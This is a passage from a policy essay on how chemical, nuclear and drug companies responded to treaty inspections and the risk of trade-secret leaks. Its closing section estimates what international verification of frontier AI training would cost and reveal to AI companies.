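The largest omission is compensation. Paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex states that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. If an inspector sold Dixie's process to a competitor, the OPCW could dismiss him, but it would not have to compensate Dixie.

In the earlier inequality, the treaty's protections reduce the probability of a leak but not the loss it would cause. If someone had guaranteed to repay three-quarters of any loss, the small specialty firm's expected loss from leaks would have fallen from $20,000 a year to $5,000, and the firm would have gained from the treaty without any change in the inspections.

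A guarantee would have been hard to administer. A company that discovered a theft years later would have to prove that the secret had leaked through an inspector rather than a former employee. A dishonest company could also blame an inspection for a loss that had another cause. Those are good reasons for an international body with a limited budget to refuse liability, but they leave a company to bear the loss if the secret behind its best product leaks.

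The industry also had to accept foreign inspectors, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to include people from America's political adversaries and economic competitors. In a challenge inspection, no citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team. Part II has no such rule for routine visits, so a government can only reject inspectors by name.

The host also can't search the inspectors' notes, unlike the notebooks in the French trial, because Part II gives the inspection team's papers the same protection as a diplomat's. At the end of a visit, the team must list the samples and give the host copies of the written information it is taking away. The company can then check what the inspectors have declared, but not what they remember or have written elsewhere.

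### What national laws added

American companies turned to Congress for some protections the treaty lacked. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that they wanted trade secrets protected from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. They also wanted a simple procedure for settling claims. The office noted that the US government might be asked to pay for damage done by international inspectors, but would have to accept that liability voluntarily.

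The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets a company sue the United States in an American court if an OPCW inspector wrongfully harms it or takes its property. American taxpayers therefore cover a risk that the OPCW refused to take on. The company still has to prove what happened and what it lost.

The same act exempts confidential business information obtained under the treaty from the Freedom of Information Act. The government may still pass such information to the OPCW, congressional committees and law enforcement agencies. An American official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. These rules address leaks from the government itself, which the Confidentiality Annex couldn't prevent, since a company's declaration goes through its own government before it reaches the OPCW.

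Congress also narrowed the Convention's rules on samples. Under Part II, inspectors who think off-site analysis is necessary may send samples to laboratories designated by the OPCW, at least two of which must analyze them. The act forbids sending samples from American inspections to laboratories outside the United States. This protects trade secrets such as a catalyst well, but if every country did the same, only laboratories in the country suspected of a violation could analyze the samples taken there.

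Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, under which DESNZ now collects declarations, also makes it a crime to disclose, without authorisation, information about a particular business that was obtained under the act or the Convention. Disclosure is lawful if the business consents or if it serves a listed purpose, such as carrying out the Convention or investigating a crime. Under the Confidentiality Annex, only the consent of states has a formal role.

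The American protections came too late to explain why the industry supported the treaty. Congress passed the act in October 1998, a year and a half after CMA helped win the ratification vote, and in July 1999 the government was still proposing detailed rules in the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. When Webber told the Senate in April 1997 that companies had the protection they needed, he was relying on the treaty text, which included the clause that left them without compensation from the OPCW.

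## What inspections since 1997 show about the protections

OPCW inspectors began their visits in June 1997. Smithson's essay *Still Rudderless* reports that they had carried out more than 500 inspections by mid-June 1999, 120 of them at commercial plants. American chemical companies received none of these routine visits because the US government hadn't yet told the OPCW where their plants were.

Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law implementing the treaty, and then federal agencies argued over who would run the programme. The American industry declaration reached the OPCW in early May 2000, three years late. In the meantime, Tucker wrote, companies in the European Union bore most of the burden of inspections. Smithson reported that Italy, France, Germany and China had threatened to stop inspections until the United States filed its declaration. According to Tucker, the European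 states did refuse further inspections in 1999.

CMA had asked the Senate to ratify the treaty partly so that foreign rivals would carry the same burdens as its members. For the first three years, only the rivals carried them, although Congress and the agencies caused the delay, not CMA.

### Five thousand plants and 200 visits a year

The OPCW carried out 140 industry inspections in 2000. In February 2001 its Director-General warned that unpaid contributions from member states might force it to cut the number to 25. The OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW 2025) lists 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The total passed 3,000 some time ago (Diplomat Magazine, *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone*).

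The table shows the visits of 2024 by type of plant. The last column divides the inspectors' working days by the number of visits.

| Plants | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
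| **All** | **5,072** | **200** | **4%** | **11** |

At these rates a Schedule 2 plant can expect a visit about every five and a half years, and a plant making other organic chemicals about every 32 years. (The cap on visits to each country makes the second figure much longer in countries with large industries.)

More than two-thirds of the inspections now go to firms like Dixie Chemical, which make nothing on the schedules. In the early years, inspectors concentrated on scheduled chemicals, and therefore on the few countries that make most of them. Only 24 states have Schedule 2 plants open to inspection, while 80 have plants in the organic chemicals group. The shift has spread inspections across more countries, as the industry wanted in 1991. China, an important competitor, received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

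### Staff time and money

The OPCW's statistics cover inspectors' time but not plant staff's time, so they can't be used to check the estimate by Dixie's Ralph Johnson that an inspection might cost $50,000. Inspector days are a rough guide to the scale of a visit, though they may include travel and report writing. Inspectors spend more than twice as much time on a visit to a Schedule 2 plant as on a visit to a plant like Dixie's, and the Schedule 2 visit presumably takes more of the host's time too.

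Only 4 per cent of eligible plants are inspected in a given year, so for most companies paperwork is a more regular burden than inspections. Their declarations are often incomplete or wrong. After 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three more visits turned out to be unnecessary because mistakes in the declarations had made ineligible plants look eligible.

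The OPCW has also reduced repeat visits. Under a selection method from 2014, a site with both Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants counts as already inspected in the OPCW's random draw if inspectors have visited it under the rules for either type of plant. It should therefore be selected less often.

### Complaints about leaked secrets

There seems to be no public record of a company or government formally accusing an inspector of leaking a trade secret. The commission that settles confidentiality disputes has probably never decided a real case either. It meets every year and practises on invented cases. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, told the members that they would rehearse conciliation and arbitration, and that they were well equipped to do their job "if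 called upon". She would have known of a real case, but she mentioned none. The passage on confidentiality in the OPCW's report on 2024 doesn't mention one either.

The clearest statement from companies dates from 2008, when the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the worldwide body for groups such as CMA and CEFIC, wrote *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* for the treaty's review conference. ICCA said that "no major issues" had arisen with the Technical Secretariat's protection of business information. That leaves room for minor issues, and ICCA had some reason to call the Confidentiality Annex a success because it had contributed to it. But ICCA complained freely about other things in the same paper, so it probably would have mentioned a serious leak if its members had told it of one.

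They may not have known, since a company might never connect a theft with an inspection. Suppose that q is the chance that a visit leaks a valuable secret, and d is the chance that the company notices, traces the leak to the inspection and complains in public. If all visits carry the same risk, the chance of hearing no complaint after 3,000 of them is

(1 − q × d)³⁰⁰⁰

In the earlier example, the small specialty firm lost from the treaty if 1 visit in 10 leaked a secret and gained if only 1 in 100 did. At the higher rate, even if companies detected just 1 leak in 100, the chance of no complaint in 3,000 visits would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A leak rate of 1 in 10 is therefore hard to reconcile with the lack of complaints unless companies miss nearly every leak. A rate of 1 in 100 is much easier to reconcile with it, since the chance of no complaint would be about 22 per cent if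 companies detected 1 leak in 20.

The record is therefore evidence against the specialty firm's worst fear, but it can't show whether the risk is small or zero. It also includes only complaints that became public. If a government privately raised a suspected leak with the Director-General and accepted the answer, the complaint would not appear in these figures.

### Attacks on the OPCW itself

The OPCW holds declarations from thousands of plants. A thief who broke into its computers could read about many companies at once, without joining an inspection team.

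In October 2018 the Dutch government disclosed that in April it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to get into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. The OPCW was then dealing with the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, for which Britain blamed Russia. The officers were probably after information on that case rather than companies' trade secrets. A few weeks after the attempt, before the public knew of it, the OPCW's deputy head assured the confidentiality commission that states' information was "fully protected at all times". The OPCW (2018) published the remark in June.

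On 3 December 2021 intruders got into the OPCW's main building. The OPCW's report on 2024 cites the intrusion as the reason for a new security assessment and mentions no loss of data. By the end of 2024 the entrance had new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass, but the OPCW still needed €6 million for gates, a fence and intrusion detection to meet the United Nations' minimum standards.

Cyberattacks continue, and the same report describes a high volume of phishing and malware in 2024, much of it sophisticated and aimed at particular staff members. Governments have also mishandled confidential information. The OPCW counted 25 such incidents in one year and 10 in the next, after it had trained member states' officials.

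None of this is evidence against the inspectors. But although a company can cover an instrument panel during a visit, it has no control over the security of the building where its declaration is kept. Schedule 2 firms face the greatest risk because their declarations are the most detailed, and organic chemical producers face the least.

### What inspectors didn't get to see

Light inspection may explain part of the good record. Tucker thought in 2001 that member states had spent four years shifting the balance from openness towards secrecy. Hosts had limited inspectors' access to plants and records, sometimes so much that inspectors couldn't get the data they needed. Member states had also approved a procedure that let a host keep any recording device it thought still held data unrelated to the treaty.

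Before leaving an industrial site, the inspectors also had to let host officials copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras. Companies had been given this protection in the French trial but denied it in the treaty text, and Tucker considered it clearly at odds with the treaty. The copies would help a company find out what an inspector had written down, but also help a dishonest government find out what the inspector suspected.

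American officials were among the strictest in limiting inspectors' access. They drew the boundary of the plant site narrowly and kept inspectors out of so much of it that, according to Tucker, the teams couldn't confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The companies had generally been willing to compromise, but the officials weren't, so the OPCW inspected the same sites repeatedly. The companies thus faced more inspections because of a dispute between their government and the inspectorate. Governments had also been more protective than companies in the last year of the Geneva talks.

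Tucker was arguing for tougher inspections, but later figures on sampling support the same conclusion. From 2015 to 2024 inspectors took and analysed samples on 55 of 1,923 industry visits, or fewer than 3 in 100. They took none in 2021 or 2022. In 2024 they sampled on only six visits, so at least 36 of the 42 visits to Schedule 2 plants, where sampling is meant to be standard, involved no sampling. Secrecy may be one reason, but ICCA's 2008 paper also mentions safety, waste disposal and a lack of agreed pass marks.

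Companies have rarely faced sampling, the check most likely to expose a catalyst or an additive. The leak rate under this regime is therefore a poor guide to the rate under a more intrusive one. The inspection results are just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's word for unresolved doubts about compliance, and found issues needing further attention on 11 visits. That result could mean that the plants were complying, or that the inspectors saw too little to have doubts.

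### What the industry has complained about

The associations have kept supporting the treaty. Trapp records that after 1997 companies opened their plants and training centres so that OPCW inspectors could practise there. In 2008 ICCA suggested giving inspectors more training in reading electronic process data. Such training could limit how much a company has to show, because an inspector who can't interpret one screen may ask to see many more, although the danger at Luling came from a man who understood what he was looking at.

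ICCA still worried about those screens. A modern plant runs its reactors from a central control room, and the system stores the times, temperatures and pressures that a company most wants to hide. ICCA pointed out that these systems are designed to display data rather than conceal it, and that there may be no paper records to offer instead. It thought good management could solve the problem.

ICCA's sharpest complaint in 2008 was about uneven burdens. More than half of the member states had not yet passed the laws the treaty requires, and some plants remained undeclared as a result. Among the states that did have rules, the concentration at which a mixture became subject to them ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, so a company selling one product in several countries might have to report it in some and not in others. The OPCW's latest data show discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of scheduled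 chemicals between member states in 2023 that were large enough to declare, and differences in national rules may be part of the reason.

ICCA also wanted routine inspections to cover only the chemicals and activities described in the Convention. It described these inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. In 1991 the associations had proposed basing inspections on what a plant could make, but by 2008 ICCA was no longer asking for this.

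By 2016 the worry was that the OPCW was expanding its work on chemical safety and security. Dooley, head of the American Chemistry Council (CMA's successor), objected to this in *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, speaking for ICCA at the annual meeting of member states. He said that some of this work could be taken to imply that the industry was fundamentally unsafe and that national regulators weren't doing their job. He asked the OPCW to make the work's connection to the treaty clearer. He didn't object to inspections, and he told the delegates that an association had to support the Convention to belong to ICCA.

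The council took the same position during the pandemic. Mensink (2021), in *ICCA Support for the CWC on the Occasion of its 26th Session*, called the industry's support "unwavering" and said that companies had adapted their hygiene rules to keep their plants open to inspectors. Speeches to diplomats would be expected to be polite, but these show that for more than a decade the associations publicly complained about unequal rules and the OPCW's remit, and rarely mentioned leaks.

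### The inspection nobody has requested

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. There were none in the first four years or in 2024. The Technical Secretariat still trains for one, as the member states asked it to at their first review conference. It reports to them on its preparations in papers such as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

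States have suspected violations without requesting an inspection. When Tucker was writing, the United States had publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons but had never asked for an inspection there. He guessed that it didn't want to reveal its intelligence, or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. More recently, states have exchanged allegations about chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the parties were handling the matter through dialogue, and nobody had made a sufficiently substantiated request for anything more.

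This matters to companies because ICCA has argued that governments should pursue suspected violations through challenge inspections and leave routine inspections as they are. If governments never use challenge inspections, which are stronger, they have more reason to tighten the routine ones, which fall on the chemical industry. Managed access has also never been used to protect a company's secrets during a challenge inspection, which is what the negotiators designed it for.

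## How the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries responded to inspection

Nuclear firms in West Germany and Japan faced international inspectors about twenty years before the chemical companies did, and they too feared for their trade secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies, which faced inspectors in the 1990s, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention but resisted routine inspections under a planned addition to the Biological Weapons Convention. An explanation of why the chemical industry backed inspections is more convincing if it also fits these two cases.

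### Nuclear firms and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their civilian nuclear material goes into weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

West German and Japanese companies hoped to sell reactors and fuel abroad, and they worried that inspectors would pass on what they saw. Their American and British competitors were exempt from inspection because their countries already had nuclear weapons. In December 1967, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was still under negotiation, President Johnson tried to reassure the West Germans and Japanese by offering to open American civilian nuclear sites to the same inspections. Britain made a similar offer.

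A committee of IAEA members worked out the details in 1970 and 1971, in a model agreement usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. On a routine visit, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and may look at the plant's records. The IAEA selects these points after studying the plant's design, so that the combined measurements are enough to account for the nuclear material.

Suppose 1,000 kg of uranium enters a fuel factory in a year, 950 kg leaves as finished fuel, and 48 kg remains in storage or as scrap. Inspectors have to explain the other 2 kg, which may be only measurement error. They can do this by weighing and sampling uranium at the entrance, the exit and the storage area, without watching how the factory makes its fuel pellets.

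The model agreement also requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. Inspectors can read the most sensitive designs on site instead of taking copies to Vienna, and a state can reject an inspector. All of these ideas also appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Nuclear inspections were still demanding. For a large plant handling plutonium, the agreement allows up to 30 × √E days of inspectors' work a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. At 400 kg, the limit is 30 × 20 = 600 days a year, while the average visit to a Schedule 2 chemical plant in 2024 took 18 days of inspectors' work.

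In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that no member country or plant operator had ever complained that the IAEA had compromised a trade secret. Its source was a personal communication from Lawrence Scheinman, a Cornell University scholar who also sat on the advisory panel for the office's wider study. He was well placed to know, but one person's word is weak evidence for a claim about all member countries and plant operators. CMA was still encouraged, and saw "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW would also protect the trade secrets of CMA's members.

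No one seems to have publicly complained of a stolen trade secret since then, although companies may have missed some leaks, as they may have with the chemical inspections. The known disputes are about other things. In 2004 Brazil screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and the IAEA eventually agreed to inspect without a full view of them. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of leaking confidential information, but its complaints are mainly about national security. The most notorious theft from the nuclear industry was by an employee, not an inspector. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor to the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

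Nuclear firms were in some ways an easy case, because inspectors mostly need to know how much material a plant holds, which is seldom the secret a competitor wants. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that until shortly before 1993, IAEA inspectors had visited only declared sites and relied mainly on records and the balance of a few materials. Scheinman expected secrecy to be a harder problem in the chemical industry, where competition was more intense.

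Nuclear firms also had little choice but to accept inspection. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. A West German or Japanese company that escaped inspection would have risked its fuel supply and foreign sales, whereas chemical companies had far less trade at stake.

### The drug industry's two positions

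During the American ratification debate, the drug and biotechnology industries joined the chemical companies in supporting the treaty. The White House fact sheet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* listed as supporters the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), with over 100 member companies, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, with over 650 companies and affiliates.

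This support probably placed little burden on drug companies. Most medicines are made by chemical synthesis, as Rosenberg pointed out in *Allergic Reaction* (2001), so drug plants can fall into the Convention's group of other organic chemicals. But many drugs sell in amounts far below that group's threshold.

The Biological Weapons Convention was a more serious matter for pharmaceutical companies. It had no inspectors, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to make violations harder to hide. Under the draft, states would declare the sites most useful to a weapons maker, and inspectors could investigate a suspected violation anywhere. They could also visit declared sites without suspecting a violation, either at random or to clear up a question about a declaration.

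PhRMA accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed the visits. It set out this position in an article with the Federation of American Scientists, which thought the visits essential, first printed in August 2000. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2016) states that industry did not believe the value of the visits outweighed the risk to its proprietary information and reputation.

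A biological secret can be as small as a few living cells, and a thief who takes them can grow as many more as he likes, whereas someone who steals a chemical recipe still has to make it work. The same article describes an American bill of 1999, which recognised that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

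The Office of Technology Assessment put the average after-tax investment behind a new drug at $194 million, against $25 million for a new pesticide. Suppose that a plant has a 3 per cent chance of a visit each year, that 1 visit in 100 leaks a secret, and that a leak wipes out the whole investment. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.01 × $194 million, or about $58,000 a year, for the drug maker and $7,500 for the pesticide maker. (The pesticide figure dates from 1983, so the true gap was smaller. Patents also protect many drugs, and a leak would rarely destroy the entire investment.)

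Drug companies also worried about their reputations. In July 1998 the presidents of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute wrote to the White House to oppose "clarification visits", which were meant to resolve questions about a declaration. They called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection" and, according to the trade reporter Seachrist, feared it would bring a company the same bad press as a real accusation. In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance Protocol*, an essay setting out PhRMA's position, Woollett (1998) added the cost of new regulation to these fears and asked for due process and a presumption of innocence.

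The associations also argued that random visits wouldn't work, because they would come with plenty of notice and a company making weapons could flush its equipment with bleach before the inspectors arrived. They preferred extensive declarations, backed by surprise inspections after a tribunal had heard the evidence in secret.

The bleach argument has some merit, but the alternative, surprise inspections, was also convenient for drug companies. An honest company had little reason to expect one, so it could support even very intrusive inspections with almost no burden to itself.

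### How heavy the visits would have been

Dando examined the July 1998 draft in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, a University of Bradford briefing that favoured the protocol. Dando expected states to declare between 1,600 and 3,200 sites worldwide, and inspectors to make about 100 visits and inspections a year, some 30 of them to biodefence sites and former weapons plants. If the other 70 went to ordinary declared sites, each site would have a 2 to 4 per cent chance of a visit in a given year, similar to that of a chemical plant today.

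The draft limited each visit to 48 hours and capped the team at four or six people (negotiators hadn't settled which). Inspectors could take samples only if the company offered them. Klotz and colleagues found the draft's rules for managed access nearly identical to those the chemical industry had helped develop. The text therefore gave drug companies at least as much protection as chemical companies had accepted. Dando thought the drug companies' objections predated this version of the text, but PhRMA still opposed the visits two years later.

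Drug companies were also used to inspectors, including foreign ones. Some American firms that sold injectable drugs in Britain had to admit the British medicines regulator to their plants and pay for the inspection. But the regulator gave one or two months' notice and needed the company's permission to release information. Its inspections could also open a market to the company, which a visit under the protocol would not have done.

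European companies seem to have been more willing. Rosenberg wrote that they had cooperated with their governments on policies that supported the protocol, and that many belonged to the same multinational groups as the American companies. This would be important evidence, because it would mean that companies with similar secrets took different positions in Europe and the United States. However, Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol and named no European company or association. Dando records that Britain and the European Federation for Biotechnology held meetings for industry in Brussels and Vienna in May 1998. These meetings show that European governments were consulting companies, but they don't show that the companies agreed.

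Governments also tested the visits. By mid-2001, countries other than the United States had reported 12 trials, half of which involved several countries or foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, all 12 reports concluded that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect confidential information. Most of the governments that ran the trials wanted the protocol, so their reports were likely to be somewhat optimistic. None of the trials seems to have included a planted spy like the one at Luling.

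The United States submitted no official trial reports, although the 1999 bill had called for trials at American companies. In a 2004 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, American industry scientists set out detailed plans for trials, but by then there was no protocol to test. The chemical industry, by contrast, had held trials such as the one at Luling well before its ratification debate.

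### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. Few delegations wanted to carry on without the Americans. The Acronym Institute (2001), which followed the talks, wrote that the delegations could not even agree on a final report.

Protecting business secrets was one of the stated reasons. Mahley argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that even ordinary facts about a biological plant could be valuable, since its total capacity reveals the size of its market. A company that used the draft's protections might look as if it had something to hide, and competitors could exploit this by making false allegations. The drug associations also feared for their secrets and reputation. The Washington Post's *U.S. kills germ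 warfare pact* (2001) mentioned the risk to commercial concerns before the risk to national security.

Most of Mahley's statement, however, was about other problems. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks and didn't want to expose it. It also wanted to keep its export controls, which some delegations hoped to abolish. Above all, Mahley thought the inspections couldn't work. Thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites were potentially relevant, and the list kept changing. He said even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, the protocol would still have been unacceptable to the United States even if it had protected every trade secret perfectly.

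Other officials made the same case. Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey of the State Department had testified that a chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one would weigh only pounds (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). He added that the equipment to make the biological arsenal could fit into a small space in an unremarkable building.

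This objection predated the associations' 1998 letter. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), the United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it considered the Biological Weapons Convention impossible to verify through international inspections. The American position on trade secrets was less consistent. In September 2000, Mahley told Congress he was confident that companies' information could be protected as well as it was under the chemical treaty. The new administration took the opposite view the following summer. According to Rosenberg, the associations were keeping quiet at that time to avoid blame from either side.

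Rosenberg accused officials of encouraging industry's complaints and using them to hide the government's own concerns. She was not neutral, but American negotiators had done something similar in the chemical weapons talks, where they often stressed companies' secrets although military secrets were the bigger problem.

Industry may have had more influence on the draft than on the final decision. By 2001 the text did not require confidential information in declarations, ruled out sampling on visits not prompted by suspicion, and let the host country control access. Rosenberg attributed the last two limits to American pressure and said they suited the American biotechnology industry. Officials then criticised the draft as too weak. But the associations couldn't dictate American policy, since the draft proposal for clarification visits had gone ahead in 1998 over their protest.

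Ward thought the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define quantities of dangerous microbes that would count as lawful, and China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted an outside panel to be able to overrule a country that refused an export licence. The protocol's supporters were much more optimistic. Rissanen (2001), in *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol*, noted that more than forty delegations had welcomed the chairman's compromise text, and that European foreign ministers believed an agreement was within reach. Nobody can know who was right, but the drug industry doesn't seem to have been the decisive obstacle on either account.

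### The three industries compared

| | Chemical | Nuclear | Drugs and biotechnology (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the weapon | Listed ingredients, with many lawful uses | A few materials essential to any bomb | Ordinary equipment and microbes, with few outward signs of misuse |
| Value and portability of secrets | High for specialty firms, lower for bulk producers | High for enrichment, but hard to use without a large plant | Very high, and a strain fits in a vial |
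| Public image | Damaged by Agent Orange and Bhopal | Already tied to the bomb | Makers of medicine, with a good name to protect |
| Trade at stake | About 1 per cent of American exports, by CMA's highest figure | Fuel supplies and foreign sales | No comparable penalty in the draft |
| Prior regulation | Heavy, mostly domestic | Heavy, with some earlier international safeguards | Heavy, with some foreign inspectors |
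| Role in drafting | Regular meetings with negotiators and trial inspections | Mainly through governments | Technical advice and protests |
| Response to routine inspection | Main associations supported it | Firms complied, after winning limits | Main associations opposed it |

The drug companies had at least as much experience of regulation as the chemical industry and still rejected inspections, which is evidence against the idea that long experience of regulation made the chemical industry accept them. The draft protocol also copied the chemical industry's rules for protecting secrets, so good rules weren't enough to persuade the drug companies either.

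Public image is a good explanation for how the chemical and drug industries responded. After Bhopal, a chemical company could improve its reputation by supporting a ban and accepting inspections, while a drug company already had a good reputation that a visit from weapons inspectors could only damage. In the earlier inequality, the value of a better image was positive for the chemical company and perhaps negative for the drug company.

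The drug industry also differed from the chemical and nuclear industries in that its companies could stay outside an inspection regime without a trade penalty. The threat of such a penalty helps explain CMA's lobbying in 1997 more than its commitment in 1987.

The industries also differ in how much what inspectors need to check overlaps with what companies want to hide. The two are mostly separate in a fuel factory, and inspectors at a chemical plant can often test for nerve agents without learning the company's recipe. But a biological inspector may need to know which organism is in the tank, and that organism may be the secret. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

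These comparisons can rule out simple explanations, but they can't show which of the remaining ones matters most. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and there are only three cases. Several conditions also differed at once. Compared with the chemical companies, the drug companies had more portable secrets, a better image and less trade at stake, so any of these could account for their resistance.

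The responses aren't fully comparable, either. Nuclear firms obeyed rules their governments had accepted, while the chemical and drug associations were lobbying over treaties their own country might still reject. The American government wanted the nuclear and chemical treaties and had doubts about the biological protocol from the start, so its attitude could explain much of the pattern even if the industries' incentives are ignored. The European drug companies are the best test of this, because they had similar secrets but their governments wanted the protocol. If Rosenberg described them correctly, a company's willingness to accept inspectors depended a good deal on what its government wanted.

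## What inspection would cost and offer AI companies

No treaty sends inspectors into AI companies, so there is no record of visits and complaints to study like the one for chemical plants. But we can estimate what a company would gain and lose, and compare this with what the chemical companies faced.

Suppose a group of countries including the United States and China agrees to limit the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Inspectors, some of them foreign, would check that data centres and developers comply. Training a model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months and produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The limit would not apply to inference, which is running a finished model to answer customers' questions.

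Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt until someone shows how to continue safely. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) must be in a monitored facility.

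The limit is low. The draft's own estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Companies could keep selling their existing models, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, but would have to stop research on more capable ones.

Other rules would burden a developer much less. Daley gives the example of a treaty that requires companies to declare large training runs and let monitors follow them, but does not limit their size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers a rule that developers must test new models for certain dangers before releasing them widely.

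### What inspectors would need to see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

The basic method resembles nuclear accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The company logs what the chips do, and inspectors check samples of the log and assess whether the unexplained chip-hours could hide a violation.

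For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose inspectors can account for all but 100,000 of these. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a plausible round figure for an H100), the missing hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft treaty, that is too little for a banned run but enough for one that would need approval.

Each check gives away something besides the answer.

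| Check | What inspectors learn | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | The company's computing capacity and its plans to expand |
| Power meters | When the chips are working hard | The timing of training runs and breakdowns |
| Network measurements | Whether chips exchange data as they would in training | How the company connects its chips and divides the work |
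| Training records | The size and date of each run | Methods, failed experiments and release schedules |
| Repeating part of a computation | Whether the records are true | Code, training data and weights |
| Testing a finished model | Whether it has a dangerous ability | The weights, or ways around the model's safeguards |
| Records of use | Whether declared inference really was inference | Customers' questions and documents |
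| Interviews with staff | Whether anyone has hidden work | Anything the staff know |

Even the most routine of these data can be revealing when combined. Daley warns that a series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could compare the reports with satellite images, hiring and publications. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

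The weights are the most valuable item, and they can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A chemist who stole Monsanto's process at Luling would still have had to build a plant, but a thief with the weights needs only suitable chips, which he can rent. Guards who search people at the door can protect weights quite well, because no inspector can memorise a trillion numbers, but they can't stop someone from remembering a better training method.

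### Permanent inspectors

A typical chemical plant outside the convention's schedules can expect an inspection about once every 32 years, taking eight inspector days. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' draft would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips.

Suppose that inspectors at chemical plants and AI companies are equally honest, and that each day of an inspector's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something valuable. The chemical plant has a quarter of an inspector day a year, so its yearly risk is about 1 in 40,000. An AI company with two inspectors on site for 250 days each has 500 inspector days a year, so its yearly risk is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 20.

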